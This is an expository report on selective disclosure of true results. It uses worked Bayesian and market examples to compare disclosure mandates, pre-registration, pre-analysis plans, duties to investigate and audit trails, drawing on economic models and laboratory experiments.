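# Mandatory disclosure, pre-registration and audit trails as remedies for selective reporting of true results

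## How true results can mislead, and what each remedy compels

Selective disclosure means reporting results that are all true but chosen because they favour whoever reports them. A drug company that runs six trials and publishes only the two that went well has told no lie, and neither has a researcher who writes up only the one regression that worked. Yet a reader who relies on such a report can end up further from the truth than one who saw no report. Institutions meant to contain the problem include laws that compel disclosure, public registries of planned studies, analysis plans that researchers fix in advance, legal duties to investigate, and records of everything an investigator tried.

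Economic theory models the situation with two parties, a sender and a receiver. The sender, such as a firm, a researcher or an AI system, investigates and reports. The receiver, such as an investor, a regulator, an editor or a human overseer, makes a decision based on the report. The sender reports hard evidence, which it can withhold but cannot falsify, because the receiver can check it. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, argues that such evidence is credible because people can produce it only in certain circumstances. A job applicant can show a professional certificate only after training and passing the examinations, whereas anyone can claim to be a good accountant.

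The simplest rule for this setting punishes only lies. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) distinguishes antifraud laws, which forbid sellers to lie, from positive disclosure laws, which require them to make particular statements. If lying is the only offence, the seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce or say nothing, both of which Grossman counts as truthful.

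### One positive test, three beliefs

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.5. A test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.2 if it is not, and repeated tests err independently. The sender shows the receiver one genuine positive result. How confident should the receiver be that the product is good?

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability that the product is good by the probability that a good product would lead to this evidence, then does the same for a bad product. The new probability that the product is good is the first result divided by the sum of the two.

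If the sender ran a single test and would have shown the result either way, the calculation is short:

- Good product: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Bad product: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Belief: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80

Now suppose the sender can test in secret up to five times, stop at the first positive and show only that one. The receiver sees the same positive result as before, but it now shows only that at least one of up to five tests was positive. For a good product, the probability of five negatives is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so the sender gets a positive with probability 0.99968. For a bad product, the probability of five negatives is 0.8⁵ = 0.32768, so the sender still gets a positive with probability 0.67232.

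- Good product: 0.5 × 0.99968 = 0.49984
- Bad product: 0.5 × 0.67232 = 0.33616
- Belief: 0.49984 / 0.83600 ≈ 0.60

Finally, suppose the receiver sees the full record of four negatives followed by one positive. A good product produces that sequence with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128, and a bad one with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192.

- Good product: 0.5 × 0.00128 = 0.00064
- Bad product: 0.5 × 0.08192 = 0.04096
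- Belief: 0.00064 / 0.04160 ≈ 0.015

This last figure is the same wherever the positive falls in the sequence, and one positive in five is strong evidence of a bad product.

Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, gives a general formula for the secret-testing case. A researcher can run up to T private experiments, each correct with probability π, and needs one positive result to get published. The probability of getting one is 1 − (1 − π)ᵀ if the claim is true and 1 − πᵀ if it is false. As T grows, both probabilities approach one, so a positive result provides less and less evidence for the claim. With the numbers above, a positive result justifies a belief of 0.73 in the claim if the researcher can run up to two tests, and 0.53 if the limit is ten, barely above the prior. An editor gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses 1 from publishing a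 false one. If the editor publishes every positive result, the expected payoff is 0.30 when researchers test once and 0.204 when they test in secret up to four times.

A naive receiver takes the report at face value and stays at 0.80 throughout. A sophisticated receiver, who allows for what the sender had reason to leave out, arrives at 0.60 when up to five secret tests are possible. That belief is correct on the information available, but it averages over very different cases. A positive on the first test warrants 0.80, on the second 0.50, on the third 0.20, on the fourth about 0.06 and on the fifth 0.015. Scepticism therefore protects the receiver from being wrong on average but doesn't separate the good cases from the bad. An honest sender who tested once, and would have published a negative, also gets the same discount as everybody else unless there is some way to prove it.

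### Why silence does not always give the sender away

A classic argument, which economists call unraveling, holds that selective reporting should not matter, because the audience can infer what the sender is hiding. In Grossman's version, a monopolist sells boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples, knows the number in each box and cannot lie about it. If the label is blank, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Any seller with more than the minimum therefore gains by revealing the exact number, so buyers learn what every box holds even if sellers have no duty to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds N pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may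 not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

In the five-test example, a receiver who knows that the sender holds exactly five results and sees only one positive can infer that the other four are negative. The receiver's belief then falls to 0.015, as it would with the full record, so the sender gains nothing by hiding results. But the receiver can only make this inference by knowing how many results the sender holds. Milgrom states that his model assumes a buyer who can verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that one could relax this assumption by making N, the number of results, random and unverifiable, but he does not explore that case.

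*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, disclosing only the outcomes that help. If the receiver knows the maximum number of private experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many uninformative experiments and disclosing every outcome. The sender cannot prove this if the receiver does not know the maximum.

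In Dai and colleagues' main example, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3 according to whether the probability of a good state is below one third, between one third and two thirds, or above two thirds, and the sender wants the highest action possible. Suppose the public experiment leaves the probability at one half, so the receiver would choose 2. A sender who can run one more experiment can learn the state privately and report it only if it is good. The receiver then chooses 3 if the state is good and, if the receiver reads nothing into silence, still chooses 2 if it is bad. But a receiver who suspects this can no longer assume the probability is one half when the sender reports nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that under some kinds of uncertainty about the sender's capacity to run experiments, every equilibrium leaves the sender worse off than a binding promise to stop testing would have.

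The receiver can sometimes work out the amount of testing from the sender's incentives. In the model Henry (2009) presents in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, the receiver does not observe how much research the sender conducts. The sender still discloses everything in equilibrium, but has to do more research than if the effort were visible. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, points out that this model assumes the sender commits to a quantity of research at the start, so the receiver can infer the quantity and unraveling resumes. Felgenhauer notes that if the sender instead decides after each result whether to continue, the receiver cannot in general deduce how many experiments took place. The secret tester in the example decides this way, so the number of tests depends on luck.

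A report that includes a few failures may still look complete without being so. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) reports two recent results on senders who hold an unknown number of signals. Rappoport finds that receivers act less favourably towards a sender whom they expect to have more information, which is another form of the decline from 0.80 towards 0.5. Gao finds that senders sometimes reveal bad signals to imitate the mix that a better state would have produced.

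The prediction of full disclosure is shaky even in simple conditions. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a two-person laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Grossman concluded that a positive disclosure law has no role when disclosure is costless, but he advised treating this conclusion "with extreme caution" because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

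### Four things a sender can hide

The right thing for a law or an institution to compel depends on what the sender is hiding. In the most familiar case, the sender is hiding a result it already has, and the remedy is a disclosure mandate, a legal duty to report results whether or not they are favourable. Applying the mandate to all five tests in the example moves the receiver's estimate from 0.60 to 0.015. Grossman objects that such duties tend to be broad. Buyers who suffer a loss can always claim that the seller left out some material fact, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. A further difficulty arises if the receiver cannot absorb it all. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k of the N observations, and the salesman shows the k most favourable.

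A mandate is also hard to enforce when nobody else knows about the sender's investigation. Dai and colleagues give the example of drug trials that companies run after a product has won approval. The law requires companies to report these trials too, but companies have not registered them beforehand and sometimes conceal or delay the findings. The remedy is registration, a dated public entry stating that an investigation will happen and what it will measure. Registration restores the unraveling argument because a sophisticated receiver who sees five registered tests and one published result can treat the other four as negative, even before anyone enforces publication. It does not help a naive receiver who never consults the register.

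Theorists tend to model registries as stronger than they are. In Herresthal's model, a trial registry makes every test and outcome visible, and in Felgenhauer's, preregistration limits the sender to one experiment. By itself, an actual entry only shows that a test exists. Someone still has to compel the sender to disclose the result, and the sender may have other, unregistered tests.

Suppose, though, that the sender registers one test, runs it and reports it. There may still be five defensible ways to score the data. The register is accurate and the result is true, but the receiver does not know that the other four scorings came out negative. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches statistical significance is known as p-hacking. If the five scorings erred independently, the belief would again be 0.60, as with the five secret tests. Analyses of the same data usually agree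 more often than fresh tests do, so each extra analysis adds less to a bad product's chance of passing than a fresh test would, but it takes almost no effort to run.

The remedy is a pre-analysis plan, in which the researcher commits to an analysis before seeing the data. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) represents such a plan by setting the researcher's cost of manipulation to infinity, an idealisation that captures the intention. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) shows that no non-trivial statistical procedure applied afterwards can guarantee valid inference if the researcher is wholly unrestricted in what to report, so some structure on reporting has to come from outside. Knowing the researcher's motives may not be enough either. *Identification Design* (2025) considers a policymaker who chooses the action that does best in the worst case consistent with what a researcher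 has revealed. In settings the paper classes as manipulable, the researcher can reveal almost everything, accurately, and still steer the policymaker to the researcher's preferred action. A policymaker who anticipates this may still learn nothing more from the researcher's choice of what to reveal.

A sender who must publish every result can still avoid unfavourable ones by choosing not to test. Suppose the receiver in the example buys whenever the belief is at least 0.5. A sender who runs no tests always makes the sale, but one who runs a single test and must publish it loses the sale half the time, because a negative result lowers the belief to 0.20. Herresthal describes a similar 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite. In their model, the seller does not test when disclosure is compulsory, and buyers believe the seller's claim of ignorance. When disclosure is voluntary, the seller tests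 and reveals good results, and buyers learn about quality.

Disclosure, registration and planning do not help when nobody has investigated a question. The remedy is a legal duty to investigate, as distinct from a duty to report what one knows. Grossman describes a related problem for house buyers, who may have no idea what to ask because a house can have so many possible defects. He says a positive disclosure law presumably exists to make the seller volunteer the defects he knows about. Such a law would not make a seller disclose defects in a cellar he had deliberately never inspected.

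Each of these remedies depends on someone being able to prove what the sender did and when. An audit trail can supply that proof because it is a time-stamped record of actions, made as they happen, that a third party can check.

| What the sender hides | Remedy | What the audit trail has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A result | Disclosure mandate | Which results the sender had, and from what date |
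| That an investigation took place | Registration | That the entry came before the results, and that no other tests took place |
| The choice of analysis | Pre-analysis plan | That the plan came before access to the data, and which analyses the sender ran |
| A question left unasked | Duty to investigate | What the sender had reason to suspect, and what steps followed |

A record has integrity if nobody altered anything in it, and completeness if nobody left out anything that belongs in it. Integrity helps less against selective disclosure, because the one positive result was already hard evidence that the receiver had good reason to trust. Completeness would let a buyer verify Milgrom's sentence about having reported everything. If a log is unaltered but may lack four negative tests, a sophisticated receiver's belief stays at 0.60 after reading it.

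## Mandatory and voluntary disclosure when receivers differ in sophistication

A disclosure mandate matters only if senders would otherwise withhold results. The unraveling argument implies that they would not, but it can fail because some senders have nothing to report or because some receivers never ask why a report is missing. These failures hurt different people, so the effect of a mandate depends on which one occurs. To isolate that effect, we can hold the sender's evidence fixed, so that the mandate changes what the sender reports but not how much the sender investigates.

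### Senders who may have nothing to report

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied a sender who has evidence only with probability p and cannot prove having none. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) explain in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* that unraveling is incomplete in this setting because a sender with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no evidence.

Suppose quality is uniform on 0 to 1, and the price of a product equals the quality that a sophisticated receiver expects. Senders with good evidence show it and senders with bad evidence don't, so there is some threshold t at which a sender gets the same price either way. Two groups are then silent:

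- Senders with no evidence: share 1 − p, average quality 1/2
- Senders with evidence below t: share p × t, average quality t/2

The price of a silent sender's product is the average over both groups:

[(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A sender with quality exactly t would get t by disclosing, so this price must equal t. Rearranging gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

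t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

With p = 0.5, senders below about 0.41 stay silent. The threshold falls slowly as evidence becomes more common, to 0.24 when nine in ten senders have evidence and 0.09 when 99 in a hundred do. Full unraveling returns only at p = 1.

Receivers pay the right price on average here, so the loss falls on the senders who really have no evidence. With p = 0.5, their products are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.41. Senders who hide evidence get the same 0.41 for products worth 0.21 on average. If a mandate forced everyone with evidence to report it, receivers would know that a silent sender had none and would pay 0.5. Senders without evidence therefore have a reason to want a mandate, provided somebody can enforce it against the others.

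A sophisticated receiver also gains from a mandate when it has to choose between options, not just decide how much to pay. Suppose the receiver can take the product free of charge or take an alternative worth 0.3. Silent senders' products have an expected quality of 0.41, so the receiver accepts them all. But 15% of all products come from senders with proof that the quality is below 0.3, and the receiver would gain an average of 0.15 by refusing each of those. A mandate lets the receiver refuse them, which is worth 0.0225 per product on offer.

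### Receivers who read nothing into silence

Now suppose that every sender has evidence, as in Grossman's market, but a share L of receivers are naive. They understand a disclosure when they see one, but they take silence to mean average quality, which is 1/2. Sophisticated receivers know that only senders below some threshold t stay silent, so they put the quality of a silent sender's product at t/2. If the price equals the average belief, silence earns:

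L × 1/2 + (1 − L) × t/2

The sender at the threshold must again be indifferent, so this expression equals t, and solving gives t = L/(1 + L). If half of receivers are naive, the bottom third of senders stay silent, and if one in ten is naive, the bottom eleventh do. Even if all receivers are naive, the better half of senders disclose, because a sender whose product is above average gains from revealing its quality.

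Here some buyers do overpay. With L = 0.5, a silent sender's product sells for 1/3 but is worth 1/6 on average. Sophisticated receivers see that it is overpriced and avoid it if they can. Naive receivers believe it is worth 1/2, so they are glad to buy it and bear most of the loss. The loss averages 1/6 per purchase and reaches 1/3 for the worst products. A mandate lowers the price of each of these products to its true quality. Naive buyers gain at the expense of the bottom third of senders, since the rest were already disclosing and getting a fair price.

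The two problems can also occur together. If half of senders have evidence and half of receivers are naive, the threshold calculated by the same method is about 0.46, a little above the 0.41 with uncertainty about evidence alone.

### Customers who cannot understand a disclosure

Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, consider customers who, unlike the naive receivers above, cannot understand what they are shown. They point out that the earlier models, which leave no role for a mandate, assume that every customer understands a disclosure. They find that if too few customers do, sellers may stay silent, and a mandate would then help the informed customers, make no difference to the uninformed ones and harm the seller.

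A simple market shows how the informed can gain while the uninformed gain nothing. A product is worth either 100 or 0 to every customer, with equal probability. The seller knows which, has no production costs and must charge everyone the same price. Suppose 30% of customers would understand a disclosure.

If the seller says nothing, all customers will pay 50. A seller with a good product could disclose that fact and charge 100, but only the 30% who understand the disclosure would pay it, which brings in an average of 30 per customer instead of 50. The others have no reason to trust the higher price, since a seller with a worthless product could charge it too. So the seller with the good product stays silent and charges 50.

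A mandate does not change the price. The 30% of customers who understand the disclosure now buy only when the product is good, so they gain 25 each on average. The other 70% still pay 50 for something worth 50 on average. The seller can no longer sell worthless products to the informed customers, so average revenue per customer drops from 50 to 42.5. If more than half of customers understood the disclosure, a seller with a good product would earn more by disclosing voluntarily and charging 100, and a mandate would be unnecessary.

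Fishman and Hagerty conclude that mandatory disclosure should be found in markets where product information is relatively hard to understand, which can be tested by looking at where such laws exist. Voluntary disclosure fails because some customers can't understand what is disclosed, but they are not the ones who benefit from the law.

### When selection helps the receiver

So far the sender has had one piece of evidence to show or hide. Hoffmann and colleagues consider a sender who has two pieces but can convey only one, perhaps because the receiver's attention is limited. A product has two independent components, and the receiver's utility from it is their sum. The receiver sees one component and then accepts the product or takes an outside option. The sender shows the component the receiver will like better if the sender knows which one that is, and otherwise picks one at random.

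Hoffmann and colleagues call sophisticated receivers "wary" and naive receivers "unwary". Unwary receivers think the component they see was chosen at random. Selection changes which component a receiver sees, and it also lets a wary receiver infer that the other component is no better than the one shown, which she couldn't infer from a random choice.

Suppose each component is uniform on 0 to 1, and the outside option is worth 1, the same as an average product. A sophisticated receiver who sees a best component of 0.6 infers that the other averages 0.3, and so values the product at 0.9 and declines. A naive receiver assumes 0.5 for the other component, gets 1.1 and accepts. Working this through for all possible values gives:

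| What the receiver learns | Receiver's expected payoff | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One component, chosen at random | 1.125 | 50% |
| The better component, sophisticated receiver | 1.148 | 56% |
| The better component, naive receiver | 1.125 | 75% |
| Both components | 1.167 | 50% |

Hoffmann and colleagues show that a sophisticated receiver does better with selective disclosure than with a random sample of the same size for a broad class of standard distributions, including the normal and the exponential. This result can fail when very bad components are common enough and the outside option is good.

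The naive receiver accepts more bad products but also misses fewer good ones, and with a uniform distribution the two effects cancel exactly. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the naive receiver gains from selection when the outside option is better than an average product. The naive receiver loses when the outside option is worse, because a flattering report then harms someone who was already inclined to accept.

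Senders may also end up worse off. With the same uniform components and an outside option of 0.6, a receiver who expects the sender to choose at random which component to show accepts 90% of the time. A sender who secretly shows the better component raises this to 99%, so every sender is tempted to do it. But once receivers expect it, acceptance falls to 84%. The sender would have done better by promising to choose at random, if receivers had believed the promise.

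Hoffmann and colleagues therefore warn that privacy law can hurt sophisticated customers. In their main application, firms use personal data to show each customer the feature most likely to appeal to them. A rule requiring firms to ask for consent makes data collection visible, which lets firms commit to not collecting data. When competition is weak, firms may want to make that commitment, and sophisticated customers then lose better-targeted information.

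Competition can protect naive customers too. If several similar firms all show their best component, a naive customer overrates every offer in the same way and still picks the one with the highest component, as a sophisticated customer would. With a single seller, nothing offsets the overestimate. If that seller can also set a price for each customer, it charges naive customers more than the product is worth to them, and they would be better off staying out of the market.

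When competing firms set personal prices, naive customers can even be better off than sophisticated ones. Each customer pays the perceived difference in value between the best offer and the runner-up. If the best components of those two offers are worth 0.9 and 0.7, a naive customer perceives a difference of 0.2 and pays that. A sophisticated customer also lowers their estimates of the hidden components, to 0.45 and 0.35, and so pays 0.3 for the same product.

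The receiver does best with both components, as the last row of the table shows, so none of this is an argument for letting senders hide results that the receiver has time to read. The comparison is between the better component and a random one. But a law that bans selection without increasing what receivers learn can leave them worse off.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin asked participants in their disclosure game what they expected the other side to do. Senders who expected receivers to be lenient about silence withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. The threshold of L/(1 + L) follows from the same reasoning, since senders stay silent because they correctly expect some receivers to be lenient. Receivers' guesses were also consistent with their beliefs, so their errors came from the beliefs themselves, and many receivers were not sceptical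 enough unless they got repeated feedback.

That condition matters for policy because someone who buys the same product every week may learn what a missing label means, but a patient who takes a drug once will rarely discover what the manufacturer left out.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The design separates concealment, where the sender shows less than the rules allow, from selection, where the sender shows plenty but picks the most favorable evidence. Selection was often the larger distortion, which suggests that silence may not be the main problem. Some receivers partly failed to account for selection, while a minority of senders disclosed more than the theory predicts.

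Suppose a product has five independent aspects, each uniform on 0 to 1, and the sender can show only one. The best is 0.8. Showing it conceals nothing in the sense above, since the sender has used the whole allowance. The other four must lie below 0.8, so their expected average is 0.4, and a sophisticated receiver estimates the overall average at 0.48. A receiver who overlooks selection assumes 0.5 for each of the other four and estimates 0.56. A law that only requires the sender to report something would not help this receiver. It would have to specify which aspect to report, or require all five.

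*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* uses a laboratory experiment to test what happens when senders have more to disclose. Senders with two attributes revealed more unfavourable information than senders with one. They said they expected receivers to be suspicious of missing information, particularly when only one of the two attributes was disclosed, but receivers did not become more suspicious. Some of the disclosure therefore depended on senders' mistaken beliefs about receivers, and senders might disclose less if they learned that those beliefs were wrong.

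*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), an experiment published by the Canadian research centre CIRANO, applies the question to research. One participant plays a researcher who can use private information to choose the sample for a study. Another plays an evaluator who decides whether to approve the result. In theory, being able to manipulate the sample can sometimes hurt the researcher, for the same reason that it hurt the sender above: the evaluator expects manipulation and discounts the result. In the experiment, the researchers manipulated the sample as predicted but always gained from it, and the evaluators did not behave as the theory predicted. Discounting too little would produce this pattern, though other mistakes by the evaluators might as well.

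In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, manipulation helped evaluators who were inclined to approve or roughly neutral and hurt those inclined to reject. Hoffmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern for naive receivers, in which those inclined to accept were worse off. The models differ in what the sender knows and how the selection works, so they don't establish a general rule about which receivers need protection.

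In a related experiment, Degan, Li and Xie (2023, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*) varied whether the persuader had private information and whether the decision-maker faced a person or a robot. A persuader without private information has nothing to base a selection on, so that condition provides a baseline for measuring the effect of selection.

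These experiments show that many participants in simple games are not sceptical enough. They do not measure L for investors or doctors, who have more at stake and can pay for advice but also face far more complicated reports.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

An obvious objection to mandates is that people ignore or misunderstand much of what the law requires senders to disclose. The model with naive receivers helps show how much this matters, because its result depends on how those receivers respond to a disclosure.

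Suppose unsophisticated receivers never read anything and always believe that quality is 1/2. They respond the same way whether or not a sender discloses, so only the sophisticated receivers affect the sender's decision. Sophisticated receivers assume the worst about silence, so unraveling resumes and all senders disclose without a mandate. Prices are still wrong, because if half of receivers are unsophisticated, a worthless product sells for 0.25 and a perfect one for 0.75, and requiring disclosure doesn't change either price.

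A mixture of receivers is more plausible. Suppose half are sophisticated, a quarter read disclosures but infer nothing from silence, and a quarter read nothing. Senders below 0.25 now stay silent, and a worthless product sells for about 0.31, compared with 0.125 under a mandate. The mandate removes three fifths of the overpricing, and the rest is due to the receivers who read nothing.

The objection is therefore right about who benefits, but it does not follow that a mandate is pointless. Even if a survey shows that most customers ignore a disclosure, the rest may gain a lot from it. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, sellers stop volunteering information when few customers can understand it, and those few are worse off without a mandate, so low comprehension can strengthen the case for one. How much the other customers gain depends on whether the informed customers' behaviour moves prices.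 In the mixed example it does, so even people who read nothing pay less for bad products, but in the market with the single price of 50 it does not.

The length of a disclosure is a separate problem, as it was for Milgrom's buyer with limited attention. If the law requires the salesman to hand over every observation but lets him put his favourites on the first page, a buyer who reads only that page is in the same position as before. To help that buyer, the law also has to control the order and format of the disclosure.

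Governments could teach receivers how to interpret silence instead of forcing senders to disclose. A column on the policy site VoxEU recommends helping customers "to understand the sound of silence". This works in the model where every sender has evidence. Reducing the naive share from half to a fifth lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/6 and cuts the total overpricing of silent senders' products by three quarters.

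But even educated receivers cannot tell whether a particular sender has any evidence. When half of senders have evidence and half of receivers are naive, senders below 0.46 stay silent. Making every receiver fully sophisticated lowers that threshold only to 0.41, because senders who are hiding something can still pass for those who have nothing to report.

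## How a disclosure mandate changes the incentive to investigate

So far, this report has assumed that a fixed share of senders have evidence, so a mandate could only reveal hidden results. In practice, senders usually decide whether to investigate, and a sender who would have to publish the results may prefer not to.

### A secret test with a price

Suppose a product's quality is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and neither the seller nor the buyers know which. The seller can run a test that reveals the quality and costs c. Buyers cannot see whether the seller has run it, and the price equals the quality they expect.

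Under a fully enforced mandate, a seller who tests gets a price of 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages 0.5 before subtracting the cost of the test, c. A seller who doesn't test has nothing to publish, so buyers correctly conclude that there was no test and pay 0.5. Testing therefore lowers the seller's expected profit by c, so no seller tests.

Without a mandate, buyers cannot keep assuming that a seller who publishes no result has not tested, if the test is cheap. If they paid 0.5 for a product with no published result, a seller could test in secret, charge 1 if the result was good, and otherwise say nothing and still get 0.5. If good and bad results are equally likely, the seller would average 0.75 − c, where c is the cost of the test. That is more than 0.5 whenever c is below 0.25.

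Buyers who expect every seller to have tested take silence to mean a bad result and pay nothing. A seller who skips the test has no good result to show and earns 0, whereas one who tests earns 0.5 − c on average, where c is the cost of the test. Testing is therefore an equilibrium, and when c is below 0.25 it is the only one. Buyers end up fully informed, because only sellers with bad products stay silent.

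With c = 0.1, the seller earns 0.4 without a mandate and 0.5 with one. Sellers therefore have a reason to support the mandate even though it never makes any of them publish anything, because buyers can then believe that a silent seller is uninformed.

When the cost of testing, c, is between 0.25 and 0.5, the outcome depends on how buyers interpret silence. If they assume a silent seller hasn't tested, testing isn't worth the money. If they assume the seller is hiding a bad result, the seller has to test to avoid a price of 0. At c = 0.4, the seller earns 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, after paying for the test.

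The example illustrates the result in Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), which also examines whether buyers are better off informed. In the example they are not, because they buy the product either way and pay 0.5 on average. The test changes how much each buyer pays for which product, and c is wasted.

Information can matter even if it comes too late to change what firms produce. Matthews and Postlewaite show that, when income effects are negligible, buyers and firms both prefer buyers to be informed if money is worth more to someone whose product is bad (that is, if quality and income are substitutes). For example, a buyer who knows that a house has a leaking roof pays less for it and has money left for repairs, while a buyer who doesn't know pays an average price and then has to pay for repairs too. If money is worth more to someone whose product is good,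 both sides prefer buyers to stay uninformed.

### Who collects the benefit of a test

Now suppose that installing the product costs the buyer 0.3. The price is the expected quality minus 0.3, and nobody buys if that is negative. An untested product sells for 0.2. A test is now useful because half the time it saves the buyer from installing a worthless product, for an average saving of 0.15.

Under a mandate, a seller who tests earns 0.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.35. A seller who doesn't test earns 0.2, so testing brings in 0.15 more, and the seller tests exactly when the test is worth its cost. Without a mandate, a seller could hide a bad result and still sell for 0.2 if buyers believed the seller was uninformed. Testing would then bring in 0.25 more than not testing, so sellers with testing costs between 0.15 and 0.25 would run tests that cost more than they are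 worth.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) reaches this conclusion for sellers, but finds that buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent. Suppose an oil company can survey a farm before making an offer. If it has to tell the farmer what it finds, the farmer can raise the price by the full value of the oil. The company then cannot recover the cost of the survey, so it has no reason to do one, and the oil stays in the ground.

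*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) points out that the result for sellers depends on both sides starting with the same information, and argues that owners often know more about their assets even before investigating. In the example without installation costs, suppose half of sellers privately know that their product has an 80% chance of being good, and the other half know that theirs has a 20% chance. If nobody tests, the price is 0.5. A seller with an 80% chance would get 0.8 on average by testing and publishing, so this seller tests whenever c is below 0.3, even under a mandate, although the test is useless to society. Buyers then see that the confident sellers have tested, and pay only 0.2 for a product without a result.

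A mandate can also lead firms to test too little if part of the benefit goes to consumers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Consumers differ in how much they value the product, and each firm sets a single price, so it cannot collect everything consumers gain from better information.

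A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose consumers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free, and the product does harm of either 0 or 0.8 to each user, with equal probability. All firms face the same cost of testing. The most profitable price depends on how much harm consumers expect:

| Expected harm | Price | Share who buy | Firm's profit | Consumers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
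| 0 (tested, safe) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 (untested) | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 (tested, harmful) | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Testing and publishing the result raises a firm's average profit from 0.09 to 0.13 and consumers' average gain from 0.045 to 0.065. The combined gain is 0.06, but the firm receives only 0.04 of it, so under a mandate it tests only if a test costs less than that. Without a mandate, a firm that consumers believed to be uninformed could hide a bad result and still earn 0.09. This raises the value of a test to 0.08, and all firms test if a test costs less than that.

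If a test costs 0.05, voluntary disclosure is better overall because the mandate prevents a test worth 0.06. If it costs 0.07, the mandate is better overall, although consumers still lose from the mandate. If it costs 0.03, firms test under either rule and the mandate makes no difference.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, firms have different testing costs, so some never test and firms with bad results can hide among them. Under voluntary disclosure, consumers then accept some bad products and undervalue untested ones, as described earlier for senders who may have nothing to report. The additional test results that reach consumers without a mandate are all favourable. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, but say they could not find an appealing way to characterise when each is.

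Liability for harm can change how the two disclosure rules compare. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms therefore take enough care to avoid paying, and the two rules compare as they would without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all harm however careful it was. Consumers then don't need to know the risk, because they expect full compensation, so the two rules have the same effect. Firms still have a reason to test, because they can use the result to predict what they will pay in compensation and set their prices accordingly.

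That equivalence fails if consumers can reduce the harm themselves, for example by taking a drug with food. Polinsky and Shavell argue that if the law denies compensation to careless consumers, a strictly liable firm will want to disclose even bad news, because its customers' precautions save it money. For this to work in practice, courts would have to compensate nearly everyone who was harmed.

### Proving that one has not looked

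Without a mandate, the seller in the opening example tests only because nothing else would remove suspicion. If the seller could prove that no test had taken place, buyers would pay 0.5 and testing would be pointless. A complete audit trail could provide this proof, and would then discourage testing as effectively as the mandate does.

Polinsky and Shavell rule this out by assuming that an outside auditor cannot discover whether a firm has information. They admit some tension with their other assumption, that the state can discover whether a firm has information well enough to enforce a mandate. They defend the two assumptions on the grounds that the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

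*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) finds that receivers are never better off when they can watch the sender gather evidence. In the paper's model, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, chooses how much to learn, and can pay a third party to certify what it has learned. A sender who is being watched learns nothing, because that costs less and the receiver can see that it isn't hiding anything. If it is not watched, the sender is tempted to look for good news, which benefits the receiver.

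They also find that receivers can gain from a small certification fee. If certification is free, the sender learns nothing and has a certifier confirm this. A fee makes this less attractive, so the sender may look for news good enough to be worth certifying. If the fee is too high, the sender stops seeking evidence.

Secrecy also leads to more research in Henry's model, because if the receiver expects ten experiments and the sender shows six, the receiver assumes the other four failed. Henry finds that the extra research can benefit society, so a mandate that makes it unnecessary can reduce welfare. The argument for a mandate is stronger in other cases he identifies, where the sender withholds evidence.

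### When both sides gain from hidden testing

In Henry's model, secrecy hurts the sender. Herresthal finds that secrecy can help both the company and the regulator if they agree on what to do with a product known to be safe or dangerous and disagree only when its safety is uncertain. Tests are free in her model, so a company would avoid them only because of what the regulator might do with the results.

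Suppose a regulator oversees 100 products, of which 80 are safe. The regulator withdraws a product if the chance that it is safe falls below 75%. The company would withdraw it only below 30%, perhaps because it fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation. A free test gives these results:

| | Proved safe | Inconclusive | Proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 safe products | 48 | 32 | 0 |
| 20 unsafe products | 0 | 16 | 4 |

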